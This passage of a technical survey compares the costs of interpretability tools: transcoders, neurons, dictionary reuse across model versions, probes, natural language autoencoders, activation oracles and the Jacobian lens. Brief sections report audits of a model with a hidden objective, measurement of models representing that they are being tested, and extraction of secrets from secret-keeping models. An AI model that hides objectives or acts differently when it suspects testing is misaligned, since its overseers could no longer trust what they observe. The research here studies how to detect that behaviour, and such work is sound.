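Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for computing attribution graphs. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosts a website for exploring the graphs. Given a model and its transcoders, *circuit-tracer* computes the graph, displays it and lets the user change latents to test it. The transcoders must already be trained, so a researcher has to either choose a model that has them or pay to train them.

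The library first supported a small Llama model and Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders from Google's first suite for the Gemma model. Support for Qwen3-4B followed. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced in August 2025 that version 0.2 was available, along with several open cross-layer transcoders. The library also works with BluelightAI's transcoders, which have 20,480 latents per layer. Neuronpedia hosts the transcoders that Google trained for Gemma 3 as part of Gemma Scope 2.

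By August 2025, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. If the transcoders for the three models cost an average of $1,000 each, the fixed cost is about 43 cents per graph. The fixed cost per answered question is higher, because the count includes graphs that people made out of curiosity and never studied. But even if only one graph in a hundred led to an answer, the fixed cost per answer would be about $43, less than the assumed price of an hour's reading.

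### A study of planning with ready-made transcoders

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used Circuit Tracer and existing transcoders for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This is limited evidence of reuse, because Hanna had helped write the library and train the transcoders. It does show that one set of transcoders can serve many questions, since the researchers computed a graph for every example in three datasets on each model.

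One study examined whether a model chooses a word before it writes the words leading up to it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that already represents "accountant" can use it to choose "an" instead of "a". The 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

A probe might detect "accountant" in the activations at this point, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this would not prove planning, since the model might not use that information. In the graphs, they found latents for "accountant" that fed into latents promoting "an". Setting the planning latents to zero made the models choose "an" less often. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the latents' activity by five often corrected the error. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, so the planned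 word acts partly through latents in between.

The result was different for longer plans. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme ahead of time, but they seldom used that representation to shape the rest of the line.

After studying some graphs by hand, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule to find planning latents automatically. A latent counted if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word appear in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. A rule like this greatly reduces the time spent on each graph, but it works only when all the prompts contain the same kind of question.

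### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers would not need to train a dictionary if they could instead trace the model's neurons, the units inside each MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mention this option and expect it to produce useful insights, but they chose transcoders because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for copies of the models' neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Piotrowski also helped write Circuit Tracer. The pair counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder each had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's weights. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate units.

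In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, copies of neurons made up between 5.9% of the latents in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. They were active far more often than other latents, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity. In the last third of the layers, copies of neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in the attribution graphs for all but one transcoder, which had about 38%. Much of what a researcher reads in such a graph was therefore available without training a transcoder, although early layers had fewer copies.

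Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. In a pair with about a million latents each, only about 22,000 were shared, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units, counting both signs. Most of the latents on a Neuronpedia page for such a transcoder might therefore not reappear if someone trained it again.

They also compared how small changes to the layer's input affect the output of the transcoder and of the real MLP. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The latents that copy neurons reached about the same value on their own, while the other latents alone reached only 0.05.

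Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement model from the neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token. It performed poorly until they trained a small linear correction, which brought its predictions closer to the original model's than those of a replacement model built from transcoders. The correction for a layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents has roughly 200 times as many.

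Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons, so a researcher who needs to detect a narrow concept has a reason to train a transcoder or use a public one. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when strongly active, but harder to interpret at other activation levels. Graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google's transcoders.

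Using neurons also reduces the cost of descriptions. At 0.2 cents each, describing the 20,480 neuron units in one layer of Gemma 3 4B costs about $41, while describing a transcoder's 262,144 latents costs $524. Training that transcoder on 8 billion tokens would cost about $110, so using neurons could save more on descriptions than on training. However, it makes each graph larger. Keeping 64 neurons in each of the model's 34 layers gives nearly 2,200 nodes per token before pruning, compared with about a hundred for Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders.

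The main results cover only single-layer transcoders on base models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two cross-layer transcoders and found that latents writing strongly to later layers were less similar to neurons, a result they regard as preliminary.

### Neurons on the standard SAE tests

Ye and colleagues compared neurons with public SAEs and transcoders on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for dictionaries. One test trains classifiers on a few latents or neurons and measures their accuracy on new text. These are the scores for a middle layer of two models:

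| Units used | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | Not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Same model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons came close to the dictionaries, but so did a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The test therefore doesn't separate good units from bad ones very well, so it's weak evidence that neurons are good enough. Neurons did better on a test of whether a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", is split across several units. People who examined the units by hand found meaningful concepts about as easily among neurons as among SAE latents.

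Ye and colleagues also report that most transcoder latents have no close match among the neurons. This is compatible with the later finding that many latents are copies of neurons, because Ye and colleagues counted every latent equally, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that copies are a minority of the dictionary. The copies matter disproportionately because they are active so often.

### Circuits from the weights

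Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take the units from the model's weights instead of its activations. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Unit i reads from the few inputs with nonzero weights in column i of A and writes to the few outputs in row i of B. A solver chooses the weights to minimise the error on a small sample of activations h:

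minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together

A variant minimises the difference between W and AB directly, without using text. Yan and colleagues then rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones and replace the others with their average activity. If the model still performs the task, the selected units are sufficient for it. Removing only the selected units tests whether they are necessary.

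The researchers replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks included choosing the right pronoun and completing a year so that it came later than another. The method preserved the model's predictions as well as a transcoder did, with less than 1% of the training data. When the two were equally accurate, the method also needed fewer units and connections than the transcoder to reach the same performance on the tasks.

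Using 1% of the data doesn't reduce the compute to 1%, because the solver has to refine both matrices repeatedly. Comparing the number of connections also favours this method because it limits them by design, whereas each transcoder latent can read from and write to every position in the activation.

Yan and colleagues have replaced all the attention and MLP matrices together only in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and this required further training to correct the accumulated errors. Their test also requires a task with known right and wrong answers, which the Dallas graph did not require. The selected units have no descriptions, so a researcher would have to work out what each one means.

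## From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4: what a new model version costs

Every dictionary and transcoder on Neuronpedia belongs to one version of one model. When a developer releases a new version, someone has to train new dictionaries or adapt the old ones. Google's Gemma models show how long this can take:

| Model | Model released | Dictionaries released | Delay | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 31 July 2024 (Gemma Scope) | About one month | Google DeepMind |
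| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 (Gemma Scope 2) | About nine months | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | June 2026 (Gemma 4 SAEs) | About two months | David Chanin |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first suite soon after the models it covers, but McDougall and colleagues did not release one for Gemma 3 until December 2025. Google launched Gemma 4 only 15 weeks later (Google, *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, 2026), and its newest open models again had no dictionaries.

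Google appears not to have released a suite for Gemma 4. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page for developers offered tools only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia lists only Chanin's dictionaries for Gemma 4. Google may still be working on a suite, which would arrive in January 2027 if it took as long as the one for Gemma 3.

Chanin's release came sooner than Gemma Scope 2 but seems to cover much less. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page shows a dictionary of about 65,000 latents at layer 17 of 35 in a small model. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides one with about 131,000 latents at layer 30 of the 31B model. In June 2026, users could not yet search this larger dictionary by running their own text through the model, and Neuronpedia had no description for at least one of its latents. Describing all its latents at the earlier estimate of 0.2 cents each would cost about $262.

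### Why a dictionary fits only one set of weights

A latent reads an activation x by computing w · x + b, so its weights w depend on how the model arranges information within x. Training settles this arrangement from a random start. Suppose that a second model represents exactly the same concepts, but with every activation rotated by a matrix R, so that its activations are x′ = Rx. The old latent would compute w · Rx, which generally differs from w · x. The correct weights for the new model would be Rw, because

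(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

Someone who has only the old dictionary doesn't know the rotation R. Two real models also differ by more than a rotation. If their activations have different widths, the old weights can't be multiplied with the new activations. The new model may also represent concepts that the old one didn't.

Probes and steering vectors have the same problem, because they are also directions in one model's activations. How much work has to be redone depends on how much the activations differ between versions. They tend to differ little when a developer modifies an existing model and a great deal when it trains a new one from random initialization.

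### Removing weights from a model

Developers often compress a model by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ranked each weight by its size multiplied by the usual strength of its input:

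S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

They then compared the original SAEs with new ones they trained on the pruned models. The original SAEs were generally almost as good. At the attention output of Gemma's layer 12, Google's SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the new one, scoring 0.852 against 0.824. The new SAE may have had less training than Google's.

Gupte and colleagues also pruned the dictionaries themselves. With GPT-2, they could remove up to 90% of a dictionary's weights at the MLP output and residual stream with only a slight loss of accuracy. This makes a dictionary smaller to store, but anyone who already has the original can use it unchanged on the pruned model. A pruned model therefore requires little work beyond checking that the old dictionary still works.

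### From a base model to a chat model

Turning a base model into a chat model changes it more, because training continues on new data. For each of three models, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024) trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, both at a middle layer. They replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the next token.

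For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE did nearly as well as the chat model's own. It failed on fewer than 1% of activations. These were unusually large and mostly came from the start of a text or from line breaks. The researchers left them out of the main comparison because errors on them spread through the rest of the text. On the first generation of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE did not transfer at all. The base and chat models' weights were unusually far apart, which probably explains the failure.

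*Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a separate forum post, reports the same contrast between Mistral-7B and the early Gemma model. It adds that some individual latents may still transfer to the Gemma chat model even though the dictionary as a whole performs poorly. A researcher who needs only one latent could test that latent before discarding the dictionary.

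Kissane and colleagues dealt with the large activations by training the Mistral base SAE for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations. The updated SAE reconstructed activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer latents active. At the GPU price and speed assumed for Gemma Scope, training from scratch would cost about $28 and the additional training about 18 cents, including the computation to run Mistral. The saving is trivial for one dictionary, but it would be the same proportion of the cost for a suite of hundreds of dictionaries, each trained on billions of tokens.

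McDougall's team used this approach for Gemma Scope 2. They had each Gemma 3 chat model answer user prompts from two public collections of conversations, then continued training the base model's dictionaries on the resulting activations. They report that the dictionaries trained faster this way and that researchers can compare each chat dictionary directly with the base one it came from. They don't say how many tokens the continued training took.

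Most of the evidence for this shortcut concerns reconstruction. Kissane's group didn't check whether the adapted SAE's latents were still easy to interpret, and trained and tested mostly on general web text instead of conversations. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs for another 25 million tokens to preserve the model's predictions. This reduced the damage the SAEs did to those predictions by 20% to 50%, but scores on tests of the latents' usefulness rose in some cases and fell in others. When Smith and colleagues adapted Gemma 2's dictionaries to chat data, the reconstructions still lacked information about unfamiliar jailbreaks.

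An adapted dictionary may also miss concepts that the model learned during chat training. Researchers can look for these by training a crosscoder on the base and chat models together, which can give each latent a direction in each model. Earlier studies found latents with a direction only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces some of these findings to the way crosscoders enforce sparsity, so it is unclear how many new latents a typical chat model needs.

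### From one training run to another

Each generation of Gemma is a larger change than any of these. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes the models as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, so there is little reason to expect their activations to match Gemma 3's. A researcher could try to learn a mapping between the two models' activations and use it to translate the old dictionary.

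Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of models of different sizes from the same family. They ran both models on the same text and fitted two maps, one from the small model A to the large model B and one back again:

x_B ≈ P↑ x_A + b↑

x_A ≈ P↓ x_B + b↓

The training loss penalised errors in both maps. It also penalised any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. This training requires no labels.

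The maps convert a latent directly. The old latent computes w · x_A + b, and replacing x_A with its estimate from the large model gives

w · (P↓ x_B + b↓) + b = (P↓ᵀ w) · x_B + (w · b↓ + b)

The new weights are therefore P↓ᵀ w, and the latent's direction for rebuilding the activation becomes P↑ d. Doing this for every latent gives a complete dictionary for the large model.

A dictionary translated from the small model to the large one was better than a random dictionary but much worse than one trained on the large model. When translated from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the small model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the large model's have 3,584. All of the translated dictionary's directions come from the small model, so it can't describe anything in the remaining 1,280 dimensions.

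Chen and colleagues found a translated SAE more useful as a starting point for training. They translated an SAE from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, then continued training it. Reaching about 90% explained variance took 30% to 50% less compute than training from a random start, even counting the compute used to fit the maps between the models. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved.

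These savings don't account for the cost of generating activations, which the researchers assumed were already on disk. For a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B, the earlier estimate was $250 to generate activations and $80 to train the SAE, so halving the training cost would reduce the total by only 12%. The savings could be far larger for a full suite, because one run of the model supplies activations for hundreds of dictionaries and nearly all of the compute goes into training them. If the Pythia result held for Gemma, it would reduce the $110,000 estimated for the first suite by $33,000 to $55,000.

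This result may not hold across Gemma's generations. Chen and colleagues paired models trained on the same data, whereas a new generation is usually trained on different data as well. They did not test a pair such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so we can't tell from their work how much compute an old dictionary would save there.

McDougall and colleagues started the single-layer dictionaries in Google's Gemma Scope 2 from random directions, although they reused finished dictionaries elsewhere in the suite. They carried over the method from 2024, including the way they shuffled data and divided each dictionary among chips. Some of the staff time in the fixed cost is therefore a one-time expense, even if all the compute has to be paid for again.

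Translation might also avoid the work of writing new descriptions of latents, since each translated latent could keep its old description if its meaning survived. Encouragingly, in Chen and colleagues' tests, directions moved less during training when they started from a translation than when they started at random. But latents for meaning transferred differently from latents for the structure of text, so someone would have to check the old descriptions before relying on them.

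### Separate suites for the same models

When nobody coordinates the work, several groups may pay to train dictionaries for closely related models. Alibaba contributed to the Qwen-Scope suite, which covers mostly base models. In June 2026, researchers at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology published *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents a separate suite for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B.

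The researchers call Qwen-Scope concurrent work, which would explain why they didn't adapt its dictionaries. They trained theirs on ordinary educational web text with 14 GPUs. Their dictionaries cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers in the 8B model. Much of the new suite doesn't overlap with Qwen-Scope, which has only residual-stream dictionaries and none for the 4B model. But for the residual streams of the 1.7B and 8B models, adapting Qwen's dictionaries might have been enough. If the ratio Kissane's group found for Mistral applies, this would have taken less than 1% of the training tokens.

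Neuronpedia also lists sets of dictionaries for Qwen3 by Adam Karvonen and for Qwen3.5 by Chanin, alongside Qwen-Scope. Gemma 4 is starting to get dictionaries from more than one source too. Chanin's dictionaries include one for the small E2B model, and the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* aims to cover every layer of that model's chat version, with 49,152 latents per layer. Its author publishes each layer as it finishes.

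Some of this duplication is useful. Chanin's *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* includes dictionaries for three models that Google's suites also cover, but he trained them to study a design in which small groups of latents nest inside larger ones. A second dictionary for the same layer also lets researchers check whether a latent reappears, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most latents in their transcoders did not. But a latent's number in one suite has no meaning in another, so groups that use different suites can't easily combine their findings.

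### Keeping a probe up to date

Probes go out of date too, but the labelled texts used to train them usually don't. A request for help with a bank robbery is harmful whichever model receives it. Refitting a probe on the earlier example's 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each takes about nine seconds of GPU time for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B. A researcher with labelled texts could have refitted a probe for Gemma 3 on the day Google released it, nine months before Gemma Scope 2 came out.

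An old probe may sometimes work without refitting. Tsatsos's paper on the harm probes described at the start also reports that linear probes transfer from base models to distilled ones, which are trained to imitate another model's outputs. Dictionaries kept working on pruned and chat models, which suggests that the activations had not changed much and that probes should also keep working after small changes to a model. This evidence is indirect, since neither Kissane's nor Gupte's group tested ordinary probes in this way.

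Chen and colleagues tested whether their maps let probes transfer between models from separate training runs. They trained probes on the small Pythia model, then translated the large model's activations into the small model's space and applied the probes there. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the large model.

They had less success with steering vectors. They built vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another European language, each from 100 pairs of sentences, and transferred them to the 9B model. Some worked about as well as vectors made for the 9B model, while others had hardly any effect.

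There is little reason to translate a probe or a vector if the labelled texts are available. Fitting the maps requires running both models over a lot of text, and for this Gemma pair the maps have about 16.5 million weights, compared with a few thousand for a probe. Translation could help when the texts are lost or private, for instance if a hospital shared a probe but could not share the records used to train it. One pair of maps would also translate any number of probes at the same layer.

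### The break-even number for several versions

Suppose that a team wants answers to N questions about each of V versions of a model. Let F be the fixed cost of the dictionaries for one version and m the cost of one lookup in one version. Divide the cost of a probe into L, the cost of its labels, which the team pays once, and r, the cost of refitting it to each version. Then

cost with dictionaries = V(F + Nm)

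cost with probes = N(L + Vr)

Setting these equal gives the break-even number:

N = VF / (L + V(r − m)), provided that the denominator is positive

With one version, this reduces to the original formula with p = L + r. The table below uses the figures assumed for Gemma Scope: F = $110,000, L = $200, m = $20 and r = 0.6 cents.

| Versions | Fixed cost of dictionaries | Saved per question, over all versions | Break-even number |
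|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110,000 | $180 | 611 |
| 5 | $550,000 | $100 | About 5,500 |
| 10 | $1,100,000 | 6 cents | About 18 million |
| 11 | $1,210,000 | None | Never |

Going from one version to five multiplies the break-even number of questions by nine, because the fixed cost rises fivefold and the saving on each question shrinks. The saving shrinks because the team repeats every lookup for each version but buys labels for the probes only once. Over all V versions, a question costs Vm with dictionaries and L + Vr with probes. Once V(m − r) reaches L, dictionaries save nothing on each question, so asking more questions can't recover their fixed cost.

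The table is somewhat unfair to dictionaries. Nearly all of the $20 for a lookup pays for 100 labelled texts to test the latent, and the team can reuse these for new versions, just as it can reuse a probe's labels. If the team buys the texts once and the rest of the lookup is free, the saving stays at $180 and the break-even number for five versions is about 3,055. But the team also has to find the right latent again in each new dictionary. If that takes 12 minutes at $100 an hour, it adds $20 per version, and the break-even number rises to about 6,900.

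Refitting a probe can also take staff time, because an engineer may have to choose a new layer, reset the threshold or investigate an unexpected drop in accuracy. If r were $50 and m still $20, each new version would favour dictionaries, and the break-even number for five versions would be about 1,570. It would never exceed F / (r − m), or about 3,670, however many versions there were. The long-run comparison therefore depends mostly on whether a team can automate refitting more easily than the search for latents.

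The type of version matters just as much. Suppose only one of the five versions comes from a new training run, and the team adapts its dictionaries to each of the other four at 1/160 of the original cost, as Kissane's group did with Mistral. With the figures in the table, the total fixed cost then falls from $550,000 to $112,750, and the break-even number from about 5,500 to 1,127.

### When the labels go out of date

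Labels that describe what the model does, rather than what the text contains, don't carry over to a new version. The probe in *Learning to Stay Safe* predicts whether a prompt will draw a harmful response, and a new version may refuse a prompt that the old one answered. The same applies to probes that detect when the model has made a false statement or written incorrect code. The prompts are still useful, but someone has to collect and label the new version's responses.

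In this case the team pays L for every version, and the cost with probes becomes NV(L + r). V then cancels out of the comparison:

N = F / (L + r − m)

With the same assumed figures, the break-even number is 611 however many versions there are. If a language model labels the responses at $0.02 each instead of $0.20, L and m both fall to a tenth and the break-even number rises to about 6,110, not counting the compute needed to generate the responses. So dictionaries keep more of their advantage for questions about a model's own behaviour than for questions about its input, unless language models can label that behaviour cheaply and accurately.

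## Trained readers that answer questions in words

Labels made up nearly all of the estimated cost of asking one more question, whether a researcher trained a probe or checked a latent. Several groups have tried to avoid this cost by training a language model to read another model's activations and describe them in words. They train this reader once, and each further question then takes only a prompt.

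Anthropic's version is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA learns without labels to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of active latents. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts this text with the more complex outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs.

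### How an activation becomes text

An NLA consists of two networks that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and computes an estimate ĥ(z). Training minimises

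L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on this error. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it outputs, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

L does not reward text for being readable or true, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first finetuned both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, and they added a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer's writing can drift. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers also tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

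The NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% after the full training. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only a little. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that anyone needs an NLA to answer such questions.

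### What training and reading cost

The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic used one to audit Claude Mythos Preview. They released other NLAs for open models. A reader's comment on a discussion page, also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, lists these models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

Anthropic appears not to have published the cost of training NLAs for the Claude models. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,440 at the price assumed for Gemma Scope. This excludes the finetuning on summaries and the cost of having Claude write them. It also covers only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden objective, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned the objective in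 its descriptions. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although they often mentioned particular behaviours that followed from it.

Each reading requires about 500 tokens of output, so reading every token of a document takes roughly 500 times as much compute as running the target model over it. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, one reading costs 0.05 cents, and reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript costs $5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full, and they say probes and SAEs, unlike NLAs, might be usable during a model's training.

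An NLA also can't be asked a question, so a researcher has to find the answer in its descriptions or have a language model look for it. To measure how often Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and had a second model grade them all. Generating the descriptions would cost about 2.5 cents per transcript, but it was hard to write grading instructions that separated a suspicion of being tested from a description of the task. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand to check the grader, which agreed with them 97% of the time. At $0.20 each, these hand labels would cost $37, nearly twice the $20 assumed for checking a latent.

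### How often a description is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records referred to a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

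These findings concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. An auditor is more interested in claims about what the model suspects or intends, which can't be checked that way. The error rate for those claims could be higher or lower.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle receives a question together with the activations, so the researcher can ask directly about one property. In *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a copy of the target model finetuned with LoRA. Its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question such as "Is this statement true?". At an early layer, the researchers add each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

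h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This scales v to the length of h, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer, and even differences between two activations.

The training set has about a million examples from three tasks:

- answering questions about a chat model's hidden instructions, such as what tone it should adopt
- answering yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets
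- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text behind the activations, which needs no labels.

Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours on H100s, which cost $25 at the assumed price. Training one for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 GPU-hours on newer H200s, which cost $225 at the same hourly price. The researchers also trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

The main tests covered things absent from both the training tasks and the input text. On the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle found the secret word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool, and the Base64 instruction in 59%, compared with 52%. For each test, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on validation examples, so they still needed some cases with known answers.

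Another test used models finetuned on facts about 100 fictional people. The researchers gave a model only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The finetuned models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. The team couldn't train linear probes for comparison, because often only three to five people shared an answer. In an earlier study with a related dataset, probes reached 25%. An oracle can therefore attempt questions that have too few labelled examples for a probe, but these results don't show which is more accurate when both are possible.

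Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbalizers into oracles by finetuning them on questions and answers. This worked better than finetuning Opus 4.6 on the questions alone, but an oracle first trained to predict the preceding tokens was often as good and took less compute.

An oracle can also guess its answer from the wording of the question. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply. An oracle asked whether the user was Russian might have guessed "yes" from the question alone. The descriptions are stronger evidence than that answer would be, because nobody had mentioned Russian to the verbalizer.

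### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a reader that doesn't require training a second model. The lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t alters the final-layer activations at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. It depends on the prompt, so the researchers average it over tokens and prompts:

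J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

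Computing J_ℓ is the only fixed cost. The researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with one backward pass per sequence for each dimension of the activation. They appear not to have published the GPU time, but for a model with 8 billion parameters and activations 4,096 numbers wide, we can estimate it:

1,000 × 4,096 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 128 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At the GPU speed and price assumed for Gemma Scope, this takes about six hours and costs $15, and the same passes produce the matrices for every layer. Even ten sequences, which would cost about 15 cents, were enough to beat two earlier methods of reading activations as words. The researchers have released their code. *J-Space*, an outside write-up, reproduces a small example on an open model.

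Reading also takes little compute. Multiplying h by J_ℓ takes about 17 million multiplications, and scoring a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes another 524 million, together about 7% of what the model uses per token. A researcher interested in one word needs only the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. That row has 4,096 weights, like a linear probe, but computing it requires no labels.

The lens's main limitation is its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so a model that represents blackmail may produce only "black", the first part of the word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest building directions for longer words by having Claude write passages that lead up to each one. They average the activations at the end of those passages, subtract the overall mean and multiply by an inverse covariance matrix. This is almost the formula given earlier for the best linear classifier, so the method in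 effect trains a probe on generated text for each longer word, which takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The lens also misses information that the model uses but is not about to name. Given a passage in British spelling, the model correctly continued with "colour", but the dialect's name appeared in the lens's lists at few or no positions unless the model had been prompted for it. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly uninterpretable.

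### Steering vectors from a written description

Training once can also replace training a separate steering vector for each concept. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network that produces a steering vector from a written description of a concept. They used about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, with 72 example instructions for each. The best version also takes the target model's activations on the user's request as input, so it produces a different vector for each request.

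They tested this network on 500 concepts absent from its training and compared it with ReFT-r1, AxBench's method of training one vector per concept. The scores use AxBench's scale of 0 to 2:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, trained on each tested concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, unseen concepts, description only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, unseen concepts, with the request's activations | 0.608 | 0.934 |
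| Prompting, same unseen concepts | 0.762 | 1.091 |

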